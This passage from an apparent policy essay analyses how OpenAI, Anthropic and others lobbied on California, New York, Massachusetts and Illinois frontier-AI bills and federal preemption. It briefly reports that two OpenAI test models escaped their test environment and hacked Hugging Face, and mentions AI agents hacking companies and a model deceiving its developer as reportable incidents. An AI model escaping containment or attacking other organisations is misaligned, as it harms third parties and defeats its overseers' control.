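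Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025 and was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Anthropic (2025) said it would also have preferred federal rules to "a patchwork of state regulations", but that AI progress would not wait for agreement in Washington. OpenAI shared that preference but opposed the bill, which suggests that concern about a patchwork does not fully explain its opposition. Anthropic gave up little by endorsing the bill, because it had published a framework since 2023, but the endorsement did bring political trouble. The Decoder reported that David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, accused the company of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules that would hold back smaller rivals. The accusation is weak because the law's main duties fall only on developers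 with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53

In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident, though SB 53 did not require it to. On 21 August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for signs of a serious incident. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

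OpenAI was the first major developer to request such changes, and it asked for a binding duty that would apply to itself. The request was narrow, covering conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, which is roughly what had just happened. OpenAI was already rewriting its own safety rules, so the amendment would have added little to its costs while imposing the same costs on its competitors. It also needed to show legislators that it had learned something. In September the sponsors of three state frontier AI laws called the recent reports of AI agents hacking companies "a warning shot" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026).

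### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. As Salib describes that version, it applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on training. They had to publish a safety plan and take "appropriate" precautions against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster that killed more than 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could seek penalties of $10 million to $30 million.

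Trade groups representing Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft opposed the bill. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticised it as too broad and worried about fines on smaller companies, although Anthropic took no official position. The $100 million threshold addresses much of his concern about smaller companies. Clark's criticism is useful evidence on parity because he co-founded the developer most associated with catastrophic risk, and he made a familiar complaint about burden.

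Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* reports that the act also lost an audit requirement during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

| Feature | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
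| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None | Yes | None |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of training computing costs | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violation | 30% of those costs | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |
| Result | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Rewritten before it took effect | Takes effect in January 2027 |

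OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the rewritten act, while asking for federal legislation. As in Colorado, the rewrite removed both the duty and the defects, so their approval is little evidence of their motives. Leading the Future, the political fund backed by OpenAI's president, had meanwhile begun a campaign against the act's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores.

### Scholars who like the idea and oppose the bills

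Some writers outside the companies also opposed these bills while accepting that AI could cause disasters. Kevin Frazier, the legal scholar who later interviewed Google's Kent Walker, wrote against the RAISE Act. Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein had raised similar objections to SB 1047. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, replied to all three and called them some of the most honest writers on the subject.

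Frazier had four main objections. The penalties might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones. The attorney general had few resources and might use them badly. Terms such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable" were ambiguous, and there might be too few qualified auditors. Salib grants that these criticisms are not exactly wrong, but objects that they apply to almost any law. Every statute has some vague terms, every regulator is short of money, and every fixed cost hurts a small company more than a large one. A critic who rejects a bill on these grounds should be able to describe a better one and give some reason to expect it.

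Salib also responds to those who prefer federal law to state law. When he wrote, no state had a law on catastrophic AI risk, so the first such law could not create a patchwork of state laws, and later states could copy it. He also did not expect the Trump administration to support federal safety rules, so waiting for a better law probably meant having none.

Events have mostly supported him. New York rewrote its act to resemble California's, and by December 2026 Congress had still not passed a frontier safety law. But his argument is weaker than it seems, because "better than nothing" is a low standard and a bad first law can be hard to replace, particularly if other states copy it. He does consider RAISE good on its merits, and the rest of his case would be weak without that judgement.

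The exchange supports the merits defence in one respect. Frazier, Ball and Rozenshtein did not face fines under these bills, so their objections show that a person can sincerely fear AI catastrophes and still dislike every bill about them. But such objections are poor evidence of a company's motives, because no amendment can remove an objection that applies to every possible law, and a company that wants to avoid regulation can keep repeating it.

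### Massachusetts

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate went further than California or New York by adding rules for frontier developers to an economic development bill. The text of the amendment, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), includes a requirement that outsiders examine the developers' most capable models at least every 120 days.

A large developer would have to publish a report on the catastrophic risks of its models and update it at least every 180 days. The report would need enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk. Within 30 days of publishing it, the developer would have to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would get the unredacted documents and access to the developer's most capable models, including unreleased ones, and could question the company. It would then state in its own report whether it agreed with the company's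 assessment, and publish that report within 30 days of delivering it, with material such as trade secrets redacted. Developers could pay evaluators, but could not make payment depend on the findings.

A separate yearly audit would check whether the developer had followed its own framework. Illinois already has this kind of audit, which lets the developer set the standard. In the evaluation every four months, the evaluator would instead judge the danger for itself. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that this evaluation would be the first of its kind in an American state. The evaluators would look for risks of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people, or of causing $1 billion in property damage. The state could not use their findings to halt development.

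Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote to legislators on 18 and 19 August and asked them to copy Illinois. In its letters, OpenAI warned of "fragmented oversight", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Google also opposes the proposal, but the press reports do not give its reasons.

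Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, told Ryan that an Illinois audit was like an annual car inspection, while the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together. OpenAI also says the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks legislators fear. The engine comparison is fair as a description of the workload. The complaint about delay is weaker, because the amendment schedules evaluations by the calendar and does not require developers to wait for one before releasing a model. A developer might still choose to wait, to avoid having an evaluator publicly criticise a model soon after its release, but many people would consider that a benefit of the law.

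OpenAI's objection is also in some tension with its general position. In 2026 it wrote that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing risk and called for independent verification instead, which Massachusetts offered. OpenAI would presumably answer that it wants one national system with qualified testers, and such testers are scarce. To address the shortage, the amendment would require the attorney general to set standards for evaluators and help fund new ones.

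The proposal may not become law. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the House passed its version of the economic development bill by 148 votes to 2, with no rules on frontier AI. Six legislators have been trying to reconcile the House and Senate versions since 30 July. Healy (2026) reports in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* that new rules let both chambers vote on such compromises after July, so the negotiators can still reach one. On 3 December they had not agreed, and one of them, the House budget chief, said legislators might not finish all twelve bills in the same position. The bill lapses if they have not agreed by 5 January 2027.

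### The parity test, objection by objection

Developers and their allies have complained that both kinds of law are vague. TechNet asked what "social needs" meant in a chatbot bill, Frazier asked what "appropriate" meant in the RAISE Act, and Anthropic found parts of SB 1047 ambiguous even after the amendments. xAI is an exception, since it challenged the word "dataset" in California's training-data law but complied with SB 53, which also has loose terms. Reportable incidents under SB 53 include a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase that is harder to define than "dataset" and also appears in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 2630*.

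OpenAI has directed its complaint about a patchwork of state laws mainly at catastrophic-risk laws, most recently in Massachusetts, yet it endorsed Adam's Law without waiting for Congress. This is the opposite of what the selective-responsibility charge predicts. The complaint was not very persuasive in 2025, because SB 53, the RAISE Act and a Michigan bill had important overlaps and all would have made developers publish safety plans (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). By June 2026 OpenAI was proposing to write the California, New York and Illinois laws into a federal framework, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

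The complaint is stronger against Massachusetts, because its evaluations would differ from anything required elsewhere. But two days after its second letter to Massachusetts, OpenAI asked California to change SB 53, which would also have made state laws less alike unless other states followed. OpenAI could reply that it hoped they would follow, but Anthropic could also say it hoped other states would follow Massachusetts.

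Differences in burden explain OpenAI's conduct better than the type of harm does. Within eleven days in August 2026, the company opposed the Massachusetts evaluations, asked for a stronger SB 53, and endorsed Adam's Law. The type of harm cannot explain why it opposed one catastrophic-risk proposal and requested another, but the frequency and depth of outside scrutiny can. OpenAI accepted child-safety audits, usually every two years, and yearly audits of frontier models in Illinois, but not an independent judgement of its models every four months. TechNet's opposition to yearly audits of chatbots fits the same pattern.

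Liability rules are the strongest evidence in this comparison against the idea that developers accept responsibility for catastrophes but refuse it for present harms. Adam's Law lets an injured child sue for damages. None of the catastrophic-risk laws in this group lets a victim sue, and the two with a duty to avoid unreasonable risk either lost it or never took effect. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* reports that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for such harm. Companies have an obvious reason to fear this liability more, since a single catastrophe could bankrupt them, while individual families' claims would usually be much smaller. That reason is financial, and it applies most strongly to the harms that the companies' own frameworks describe as the gravest.

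OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI and Google also opposed the Massachusetts proposal. Their opposition fits cost avoidance better than selective responsibility. The merits defence is still possible, because a company could honestly think that bills on present harms and bills on catastrophic risk were both badly drafted.

xAI fits the selective-responsibility charge better than any other developer does. Its owner backed SB 1047, and the company signed the European chapter on safety, but it sued over discrimination and training data and refused the chapter on copyright. Some caution is necessary, since Musk was giving a personal opinion and was in a bitter dispute with OpenAI, which the bill would also have burdened.

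Anthropic is harder to classify. It supports a demanding catastrophic-risk law that its main rivals oppose, which is hard to explain as an attempt to avoid costs. It already publishes risk reports of the kind Massachusetts would require, but paying outsiders to contradict it in public several times a year would be a real burden. Its public record on present harms is thinner. It signed the whole European code and did not fight the chatbot laws, but it negotiated an exemption from Adam's Law and did not appear among the supporters of the deepfake bills. This could be a mild form of selective responsibility, in which a company campaigns for one set of duties and only tolerates the other. It could also reflect the ordinary priorities of a company whose founders worried about catastrophes first.

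A law that let a government block the release of a model would be a harder test of Anthropic's position. Amodei writes in his December post that the company will support such measures, but he would rather make regulators justify a decision, for instance to a court, than give them a general power to block releases. He argues that agencies with unlimited discretion are under little pressure to be rigorous and may approve more than they should. That is possible, though he gives no example. How strict his alternative would be depends on whether the developer could release the model while the court was deciding, which he does not mention.

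## Two Illinois bills on liability and audits

In 2026 Illinois legislators considered two bills that addressed what a developer owes the victims of a catastrophe, which California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not settle. SB 3444 would have protected developers that published a framework from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. SB 315, which became law in July, requires large developers to hire outside auditors and leaves victims' existing rights unchanged. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, but OpenAI had earlier testified for SB 3444, which Anthropic opposed.

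### What SB 3444 would have done

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026. Under the bill, a developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly or failed to meet two other requirements. It had to publish a safety protocol, another name for a catastrophic-risk framework, and follow that protocol until the model's release. It also had to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it released the model.

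A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through conduct that would be a crime if a person did it and that occurred without meaningful human intervention. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or with computing power costing more than $100 million.

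Gizmodo's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Cold War Comes to Illinois* linked OpenAI's lobbying to the lawsuits over users' suicides. SB 3444 would not have protected OpenAI in an ordinary case of that kind, because one death is far below the bill's threshold. But unlike SB 315, it did not require all the harm to come from a single incident, so a lawyer could have tried to add up many separate deaths to reach the threshold, though a court would probably have resisted.

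The shield would have mattered most where a developer was careless. Suppose a terrorist uses a chatbot to make a pathogen that kills 300 people, and a competent developer would have noticed that the chatbot's filter didn't work in some languages. Under ordinary negligence law, the victims' families could argue that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under SB 3444, they would have had to prove recklessness, which usually means the developer knew of a serious risk and ignored it.

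The threshold also produced an odd result. If an AI system carried out a cyberattack by itself and did $900 million of damage, a negligent developer could owe the full amount, but the developer would owe nothing if the damage reached $1 billion.

The conditions were easy to meet. The developer wrote its own protocol and could redact trade secrets and "proprietary information". It had to follow the protocol only until release, so it could have stopped monitoring the model afterwards without losing the shield. It did not have to publish anything for a new model if it foresaw no material difference from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol would also have qualified by agreeing to the safety rules in the European code of practice, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the European code.

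### OpenAI's support and its retreat

Cunningham presented the bill to a Senate subcommittee on 9 April. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) described it as an OpenAI initiative. The bill's text supports this description because it includes the same two substitutes that OpenAI asked California to accept in August 2025. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a blog post by nomadsvagabonds, called that request "regulatory arbitrage". But OpenAI asked California for relief from the state's own rules, whereas SB 3444 would also have restricted lawsuits by victims.

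OpenAI cited coordination as a reason. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team told senators in April that the federal government was best placed to lead on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could create a "de facto national direction of travel" by adopting aligned frameworks. WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) quotes her testimony. A spokesperson also said the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

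Anthropic objected to giving developers immunity in exchange for transparency. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, said that good transparency legislation should ensure accountability and "not provide a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". His description slightly overstates the protection, since a reckless developer would still have been liable. Gizmodo, citing Wired, reported that Anthropic was also working privately to change or defeat the bill.

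In May OpenAI changed its position. Transformer published part of Niedermeyer's written testimony to the Senate in *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* Niedermeyer said "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She wrote that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach, and that the company had been "silent" on the safe harbor, which some people had mistaken for an endorsement.

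This explanation is hard to accept because the shield was most of the bill. SB 3444 made publishing a protocol and a report only a condition for immunity, so a developer that published neither would have lost the shield but broken no rule. Without the shield, the bill would have done almost nothing for safety or for coordination between states.

More charitably, OpenAI may have wanted a bill to negotiate over, since legislators often rewrite bills completely, and may have cared mainly about the clauses on European and federal rules. No public record shows who drafted the shield. But OpenAI could have told senators in April that it opposed the shield, and it did so only after a month of criticism.

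The retreat probably cost OpenAI little. Suppose a developer has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of negligently contributing to a disaster for which it would owe $50 billion. The shield would save it an average of $50 million a year. If the bill had a 2% chance of becoming law, abandoning it would cost the developer an expected $1 million a year, which is less than the bad publicity from supporting it might cost. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) had reported experts' view that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records four extended deadlines and no committee vote. On 22 May the bill went back to the Assignments Committee, where stalled Senate bills usually end up.

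### Why drafting objections don't explain the support

In most of the other disputes, a developer or its trade association opposed a bill, possibly because of its drafting. Drafting problems can't explain why OpenAI supported SB 3444. A company can object to a vague duty of care without wanting immunity from the duties it already has. The merits defence would need a different argument here, such as that negligence law is too unpredictable for disasters on this scale. OpenAI did not make that argument in its reported testimony.

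The complaint about a patchwork of state laws doesn't explain OpenAI's support for the liability shield either. States can adopt matching frameworks without limiting anyone's right to sue, as SB 315 shows. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) praised the California, New York and Illinois laws for moving the country "toward a common baseline". OpenAI therefore got much of the consistency between state laws that it had asked for, without the shield.

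Gizmodo called it "particularly wild" for OpenAI to warn of existential threats while trying to avoid liability for them. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because a company could believe that AI might kill thousands of people and that regulators would prevent this better than juries would. But a company with that view should want strong regulation in place of lawsuits, and SB 3444 offered hardly any.

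The selective-responsibility charge does not fit this case well, because OpenAI supported a bill that would have reduced its responsibility for catastrophes. The bill would have excused developers from paying damages for catastrophes if they published documents, so cost avoidance explains OpenAI's support better.

### The best case for a shield

There is a serious argument for some kind of liability shield. After a disaster, almost any safeguard looks inadequate, and a jury that has heard from hundreds of bereaved families may find negligence where there was none. The main wrongdoer may be a terrorist with no money, which leaves the developer as the only defendant worth suing. Liability can also discourage a company from testing for dangers, because a record of an alarming result can later be used as evidence against it. A developer protected from negligence claims might test more thoroughly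 and publish more of its findings.

American law already has several arrangements of this kind:

- Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress capped the liability of nuclear power operators. In return, operators must buy insurance and contribute to a common pool after a serious accident. Together these provide roughly $16 billion for victims.
- Since the late 1980s, vaccine makers have had protection from most claims over a vaccine's design. People with vaccine injuries can claim from a federal fund without proving fault, and a tax on each dose pays for it.
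- Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, companies that sell anti-terrorism technology can limit their liability for a terrorist attack. The Department of Homeland Security must first review the product, and the seller must carry insurance.
- Since 2018, an Ohio business that follows a recognised cybersecurity framework has had a defence to some lawsuits over data breaches.

SB 3444 most resembled the Ohio law, which also rewards a company for following a written framework and has no fund for victims. But outside bodies write the frameworks that Ohio recognises, and a stolen password does much less damage than a biological weapon. The three federal schemes offer more in return, such as a compensation fund, compulsory insurance or official review of the product. Under SB 3444, nobody outside the company had to approve its protocol, and the victims of a merely careless developer would have received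 nothing from it.

Law professors criticised the bill on similar grounds. Gabriel Weil of Touro University told Munis that the approach was "pretty indefensible", because developers would get near-total protection for meeting a very weak requirement. Weil has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, so he is not neutral, but the comparison with nuclear power and vaccines supports his view. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that liability for highly dangerous activities typically does not depend on the defendant's state of mind. Courts have not settled whether training a frontier model is such an activity. Even if they decide it is not, developers would have to take reasonable care, which is more than SB 3444 required.

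A better bill could have required insurance and a fund for victims, and granted the liability shield only if an outside reviewer judged the model safe enough to release. OpenAI's response to such a bill would have been more informative than its retreat in May, because the company would have had to accept these requirements in exchange for protection.

### SB 315

Senator Mary Edly-Allen's SB 315 grew out of SB 3261, the bill Anthropic supported in April. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026) would have required frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish and follow a "public safety and child protection plan". Munis reports that it would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress, although Cutinello mentions only plans and incident reports in an account of the hearing.

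SB 315 omits the children's provisions and covers only catastrophic risks. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it in that form. Nobody has shown that either company asked for the change, and legislators were considering several other bills on children and chatbots. Still, Illinois is another case in which a proposal's provisions on catastrophes became law with developers' support, while its provisions on present harms did not.

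The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it unanimously six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Cunningham, who had sponsored SB 3444, became a co-sponsor of SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, applies most of its duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 1 January 2027 these developers must register with the state and share the cost of administering the law. From 1 January 2028 they must publish and follow a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, reports any material departures from the law's requirements, and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

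| Subject | SB 3444 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of disaster | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of property damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion, in a single incident |
| Publishing a framework | A condition for immunity | A duty for large developers |
| Outside checks | None required | An independent audit every year |
| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
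| Fine for not publishing or not following the framework | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| Victims' lawsuits | Barred unless the developer was reckless or acted intentionally | No new right to sue, but existing rights continue |
| If federal rules arrive | The whole act lapses, including the shield | Developers may follow federal rules instead, if these are at least equivalent and include audits |

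The duties in SB 315 "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", so the families in the pathogen example could still sue for negligence and use the published audit as evidence. A bad audit would help the families, while a good one would help the developer but not guarantee a win, because the auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, told WTTW that a developer could fully follow its framework and still release something risky.

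This limit also makes the two endorsements weaker evidence. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* called the bill "not a particularly burdensome" one and took the endorsements as a sign that the companies expected to comply easily. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, quoted in Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, thought many of the requirements were modest for a technology of this scale. OpenAI described SB 315 as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The bill can be both modest and one of the strongest because the competing state laws were weak.

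OpenAI's endorsement was still a real change. Transformer believes it was the first time the company had backed outside audits in a state bill, and OpenAI endorsed the bill before either chamber voted. Build American AI, an arm of the political fund Leading the Future, supported the bill only after it passed.

TechNet criticised the audits the day before the Senate vote, although OpenAI and Anthropic were both members. Its representative said that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. This is partly right. Auditors can easily check whether a company ran a promised test, but it is harder to judge whether its safeguards were "adequate", and accepted standards for auditing frontier models barely exist. Legislators gave the industry until 2028 to develop those standards. Unlike in the fight over SB 243, the California chatbot law, OpenAI and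 Anthropic had both publicly departed from TechNet's position early enough to affect the result.

### Two developers and their rivalry

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish catastrophic-risk frameworks, but they took opposite sides on whether having one should shield a company from liability to people it harms. Publishing a framework is therefore weak evidence of a developer's attitude to liability. The claim that developers in general want immunity for catastrophes fits OpenAI's conduct in April but not Anthropic's, and two companies are too few to generalize to the other ten in METR's comparison.

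Rivalry is an obvious explanation for the split. Munis calls the Illinois dispute the latest round in a feud between the companies, whose chief executives have traded insults over safety. Anthropic markets itself as the more careful developer, and in Gizmodo's view some of its positions "come down to marketing". Opposing a bill that critics were already attacking was good publicity, and Anthropic gave up little because the bill would probably have failed anyway.

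But rivalry is a better explanation for the publicity than for the position. The shield would have covered Anthropic too, so defeating it did not give the company a direct advantage over OpenAI. Anthropic might have expected to gain indirectly if it thought its safeguards were better, since negligence law costs careless companies more than careful ones. That would be a commercial motive, but it is one that liability is supposed to create, and a company has it only if it expects to do well when a court examines its conduct.

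Competition may explain more about OpenAI's change of mind. After Anthropic publicly opposed the shield and backed a stricter bill, OpenAI was the only one of the two defending the weaker option. A month later it supported the stricter bill as well. If rivalry pushed OpenAI to accept audits, Illinois got a better law whatever the companies' motives. The effect has limits, since OpenAI did not follow Anthropic in August when Massachusetts proposed more frequent and more thorough evaluations.

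Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 also does not show how much liability the company would accept, because the bill offered a very generous liability shield and was unlikely to pass. A moderate shield with a good chance of passing would be a harder test. The terms of Anthropic's own draft federal bill are better evidence because the company chose them.

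## Federal preemption of state AI laws and the money behind it

The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would have left people free to sue developers under state law but overridden several state laws on catastrophic risk. It was one of many attempts since 2025 to block or replace state AI laws through federal action. Developers who support such attempts usually say they want one set of rules instead of fifty. A company trying to escape regulation could say the same, so a developer's motives are easier to judge from what it would accept in exchange for preemption.

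### What a patchwork costs

The complaint about fragmented rules is strongest where states regulate the model itself. A developer can show Californians and Texans different notices, but it cannot cheaply train a separate model for each state. If one state requires a model to behave differently, people everywhere may get the changed model, including voters with no say in the law.

State requirements that are reasonable individually can also become burdensome in combination. The Massachusetts Senate's proposal would require an outside evaluation at least every 120 days. If ten states copied it but each accepted only its own approved evaluators, a developer would face about thirty evaluations a year, mostly of the same dangers. Jutta Williams, who has worked on compliance and responsible AI at Google, Reddit, X and Meta, complained in *The war is on for Congress’ AI law ban* that a "patchwork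 quilt" of regulation "just confuses the issues".

There is little public evidence on how much differing state laws cost AI developers, and estimates can easily include costs that a single national law would also impose. Suppose an annual audit costs $2 million and three states each require a separate one. The developer pays $6 million, but a single national audit would still have cost $2 million, so the differences between states add only $4 million. If the three states accepted the same audit report, they would add almost nothing. A company that objects to the whole $6 million is partly objecting to the audit requirement itself. Even $6 million would be less than 0.1% of revenue for a developer that takes in $7 billion a year, as Anthropic did in late 2025.

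These costs would burden smaller companies more, but California and Illinois exempt them from most catastrophic-risk duties. The small-business objection is therefore stronger against laws on hiring software, such as Colorado's.

The state laws on catastrophic risk also overlap considerably. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that a June 2026 draft federal bill incorporated many of the safety provisions from the California, New York and Illinois laws, with some changes to definitions and penalties. Combining them would have been much harder if they had contradicted each other. They differ mostly in degree. For example, California gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents and Illinois gives them 72 hours, so a developer can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours.

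Many other state laws address separate harms. Tennessee's law protects artists' voices, California's covers chatbots and Colorado's covers automated decisions, so Congress would need three laws to replace them. One of the clearest conflicts in these disputes was between two California chatbot measures that would have required different reminders, and California fixed it without federal help.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, gave a simpler reply in a speech, saying that states should be free to act as long as Congress does not, according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026). This is a good answer to anyone who wants to block state laws first and write federal ones later, but a weaker one to a developer that supports a specific federal law.

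### The moratorium and the executive order

In June 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to add a moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. The best-known version would have lasted ten years and set no federal rules for developers in the meantime. It exempted general laws that treat AI like any other technology, so someone who sincerely believed existing law was sufficient could have supported it. But it would have blocked most laws that make existing law easier to use, such as a requirement to tell job applicants that software had screened them.

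OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was among the technology leaders who thought the moratorium would solve the problem of differing state AI laws. Anthropic opposed it. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said many other AI companies also opposed it, although Anthropic favoured a unified federal approach. Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a shorter moratorium with exceptions for children and artists, then withdrew her support. The Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026).

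Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (August 2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were still pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI.

Support for the moratorium is some of the best evidence against the merits defence, because it would have removed state rules whether or not they were well drafted, with no federal rules to replace them. But the moratorium would have blocked catastrophic-risk measures such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act as well as laws on hiring software, so support for it fits a wish to avoid costs better than an objection only to present-harm laws.

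President Trump tried another route in December 2025, with an executive order against state AI laws. The order created no new protections against harm from AI. A president cannot repeal a state statute, so the order relied on indirect pressure. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with AI laws the administration considered onerous. It also led to the Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement on AI accuracy.

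The administration objected to both kinds of law. In an earlier draft of its executive order, described in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, it attacked SB 53 for resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risks, and criticised Colorado's discrimination law. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, counts xAI's suit against Colorado as the task force's first win and writes that the court fully blocked enforcement. That overstates the result, since Colorado had agreed to the pause.

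### What Congress offered in exchange

In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Several bills followed, and they differed widely in how much federal protection they offered.

Sen. Marsha Blackburn's draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, offered the most protection against present harms. WLF reports that it would override only state laws that conflict with its provisions. According to a blog post on stephenvantran.pages.dev (2026), it would also require developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users when designing and running AI systems. The text Blackburn published also has sections on labelling AI-made content and copyright in training data.

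Developers that objected only to fragmentation had good reason to like the trade Blackburn proposed, which would have made the rules more uniform while keeping a duty of care, but those worried about liability had good reason to prefer the patchwork of state laws. Endorsing her duty of care would have been a convincing answer to critics who say the industry mostly refuses such trades.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override state laws on AI development for three years. Those laws would probably include California's AB 2013, the law on training-data summaries. The law firm McGuireWoods found that many state rules on the use of AI would survive, including employment, privacy and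 consumer protection laws, as would common-law claims such as negligence.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition to the draft bill from industry, civil society and labour groups. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its preemption clause. In July the two sponsors introduced the frontier safety part separately as the FRONTIER Act, with a much narrower preemption clause.

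Congress dealt with children's online safety separately, in a House package that also covered chatbots. In June, Whitford (2026) reported in *US House child safety plan shows movement on preemption, ‘knowledge’* that Republicans seemed to have made substantive concessions on overriding state law. The bill, H.R. 7757, later reached the House floor, according to the Congressional Record.

| Proposal | State laws it would block or override | New federal protection against present harms |
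|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | Most AI-specific laws | None |
| Executive order (2025) | Laws the administration considered onerous, through lawsuits and funding | None |
| Blackburn's draft (2026) | Laws that conflict with the bill | A duty of care, and rules on content labels and copyright |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Laws on AI development, for three years | Higher penalties for AI-related fraud |
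| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | None, but state protections remain |
| Anthropic's draft (leaked October 2026) | Much the same rules, and state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk | None, but state protections remain |

The companies that backed the moratorium did badly on the substitute test in 2025 because they wanted to block state protections before Congress had agreed on replacements. Some did better in 2026, when Google proposed federal rules on children's chatbots and watermarks and OpenAI endorsed Adam's Law. Neither proposal would replace Colorado's original duty to prevent discrimination. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft offer no substitute for laws on present harms, but this matters less because they leave most of those laws in force.

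### How the FRONTIER Act would work

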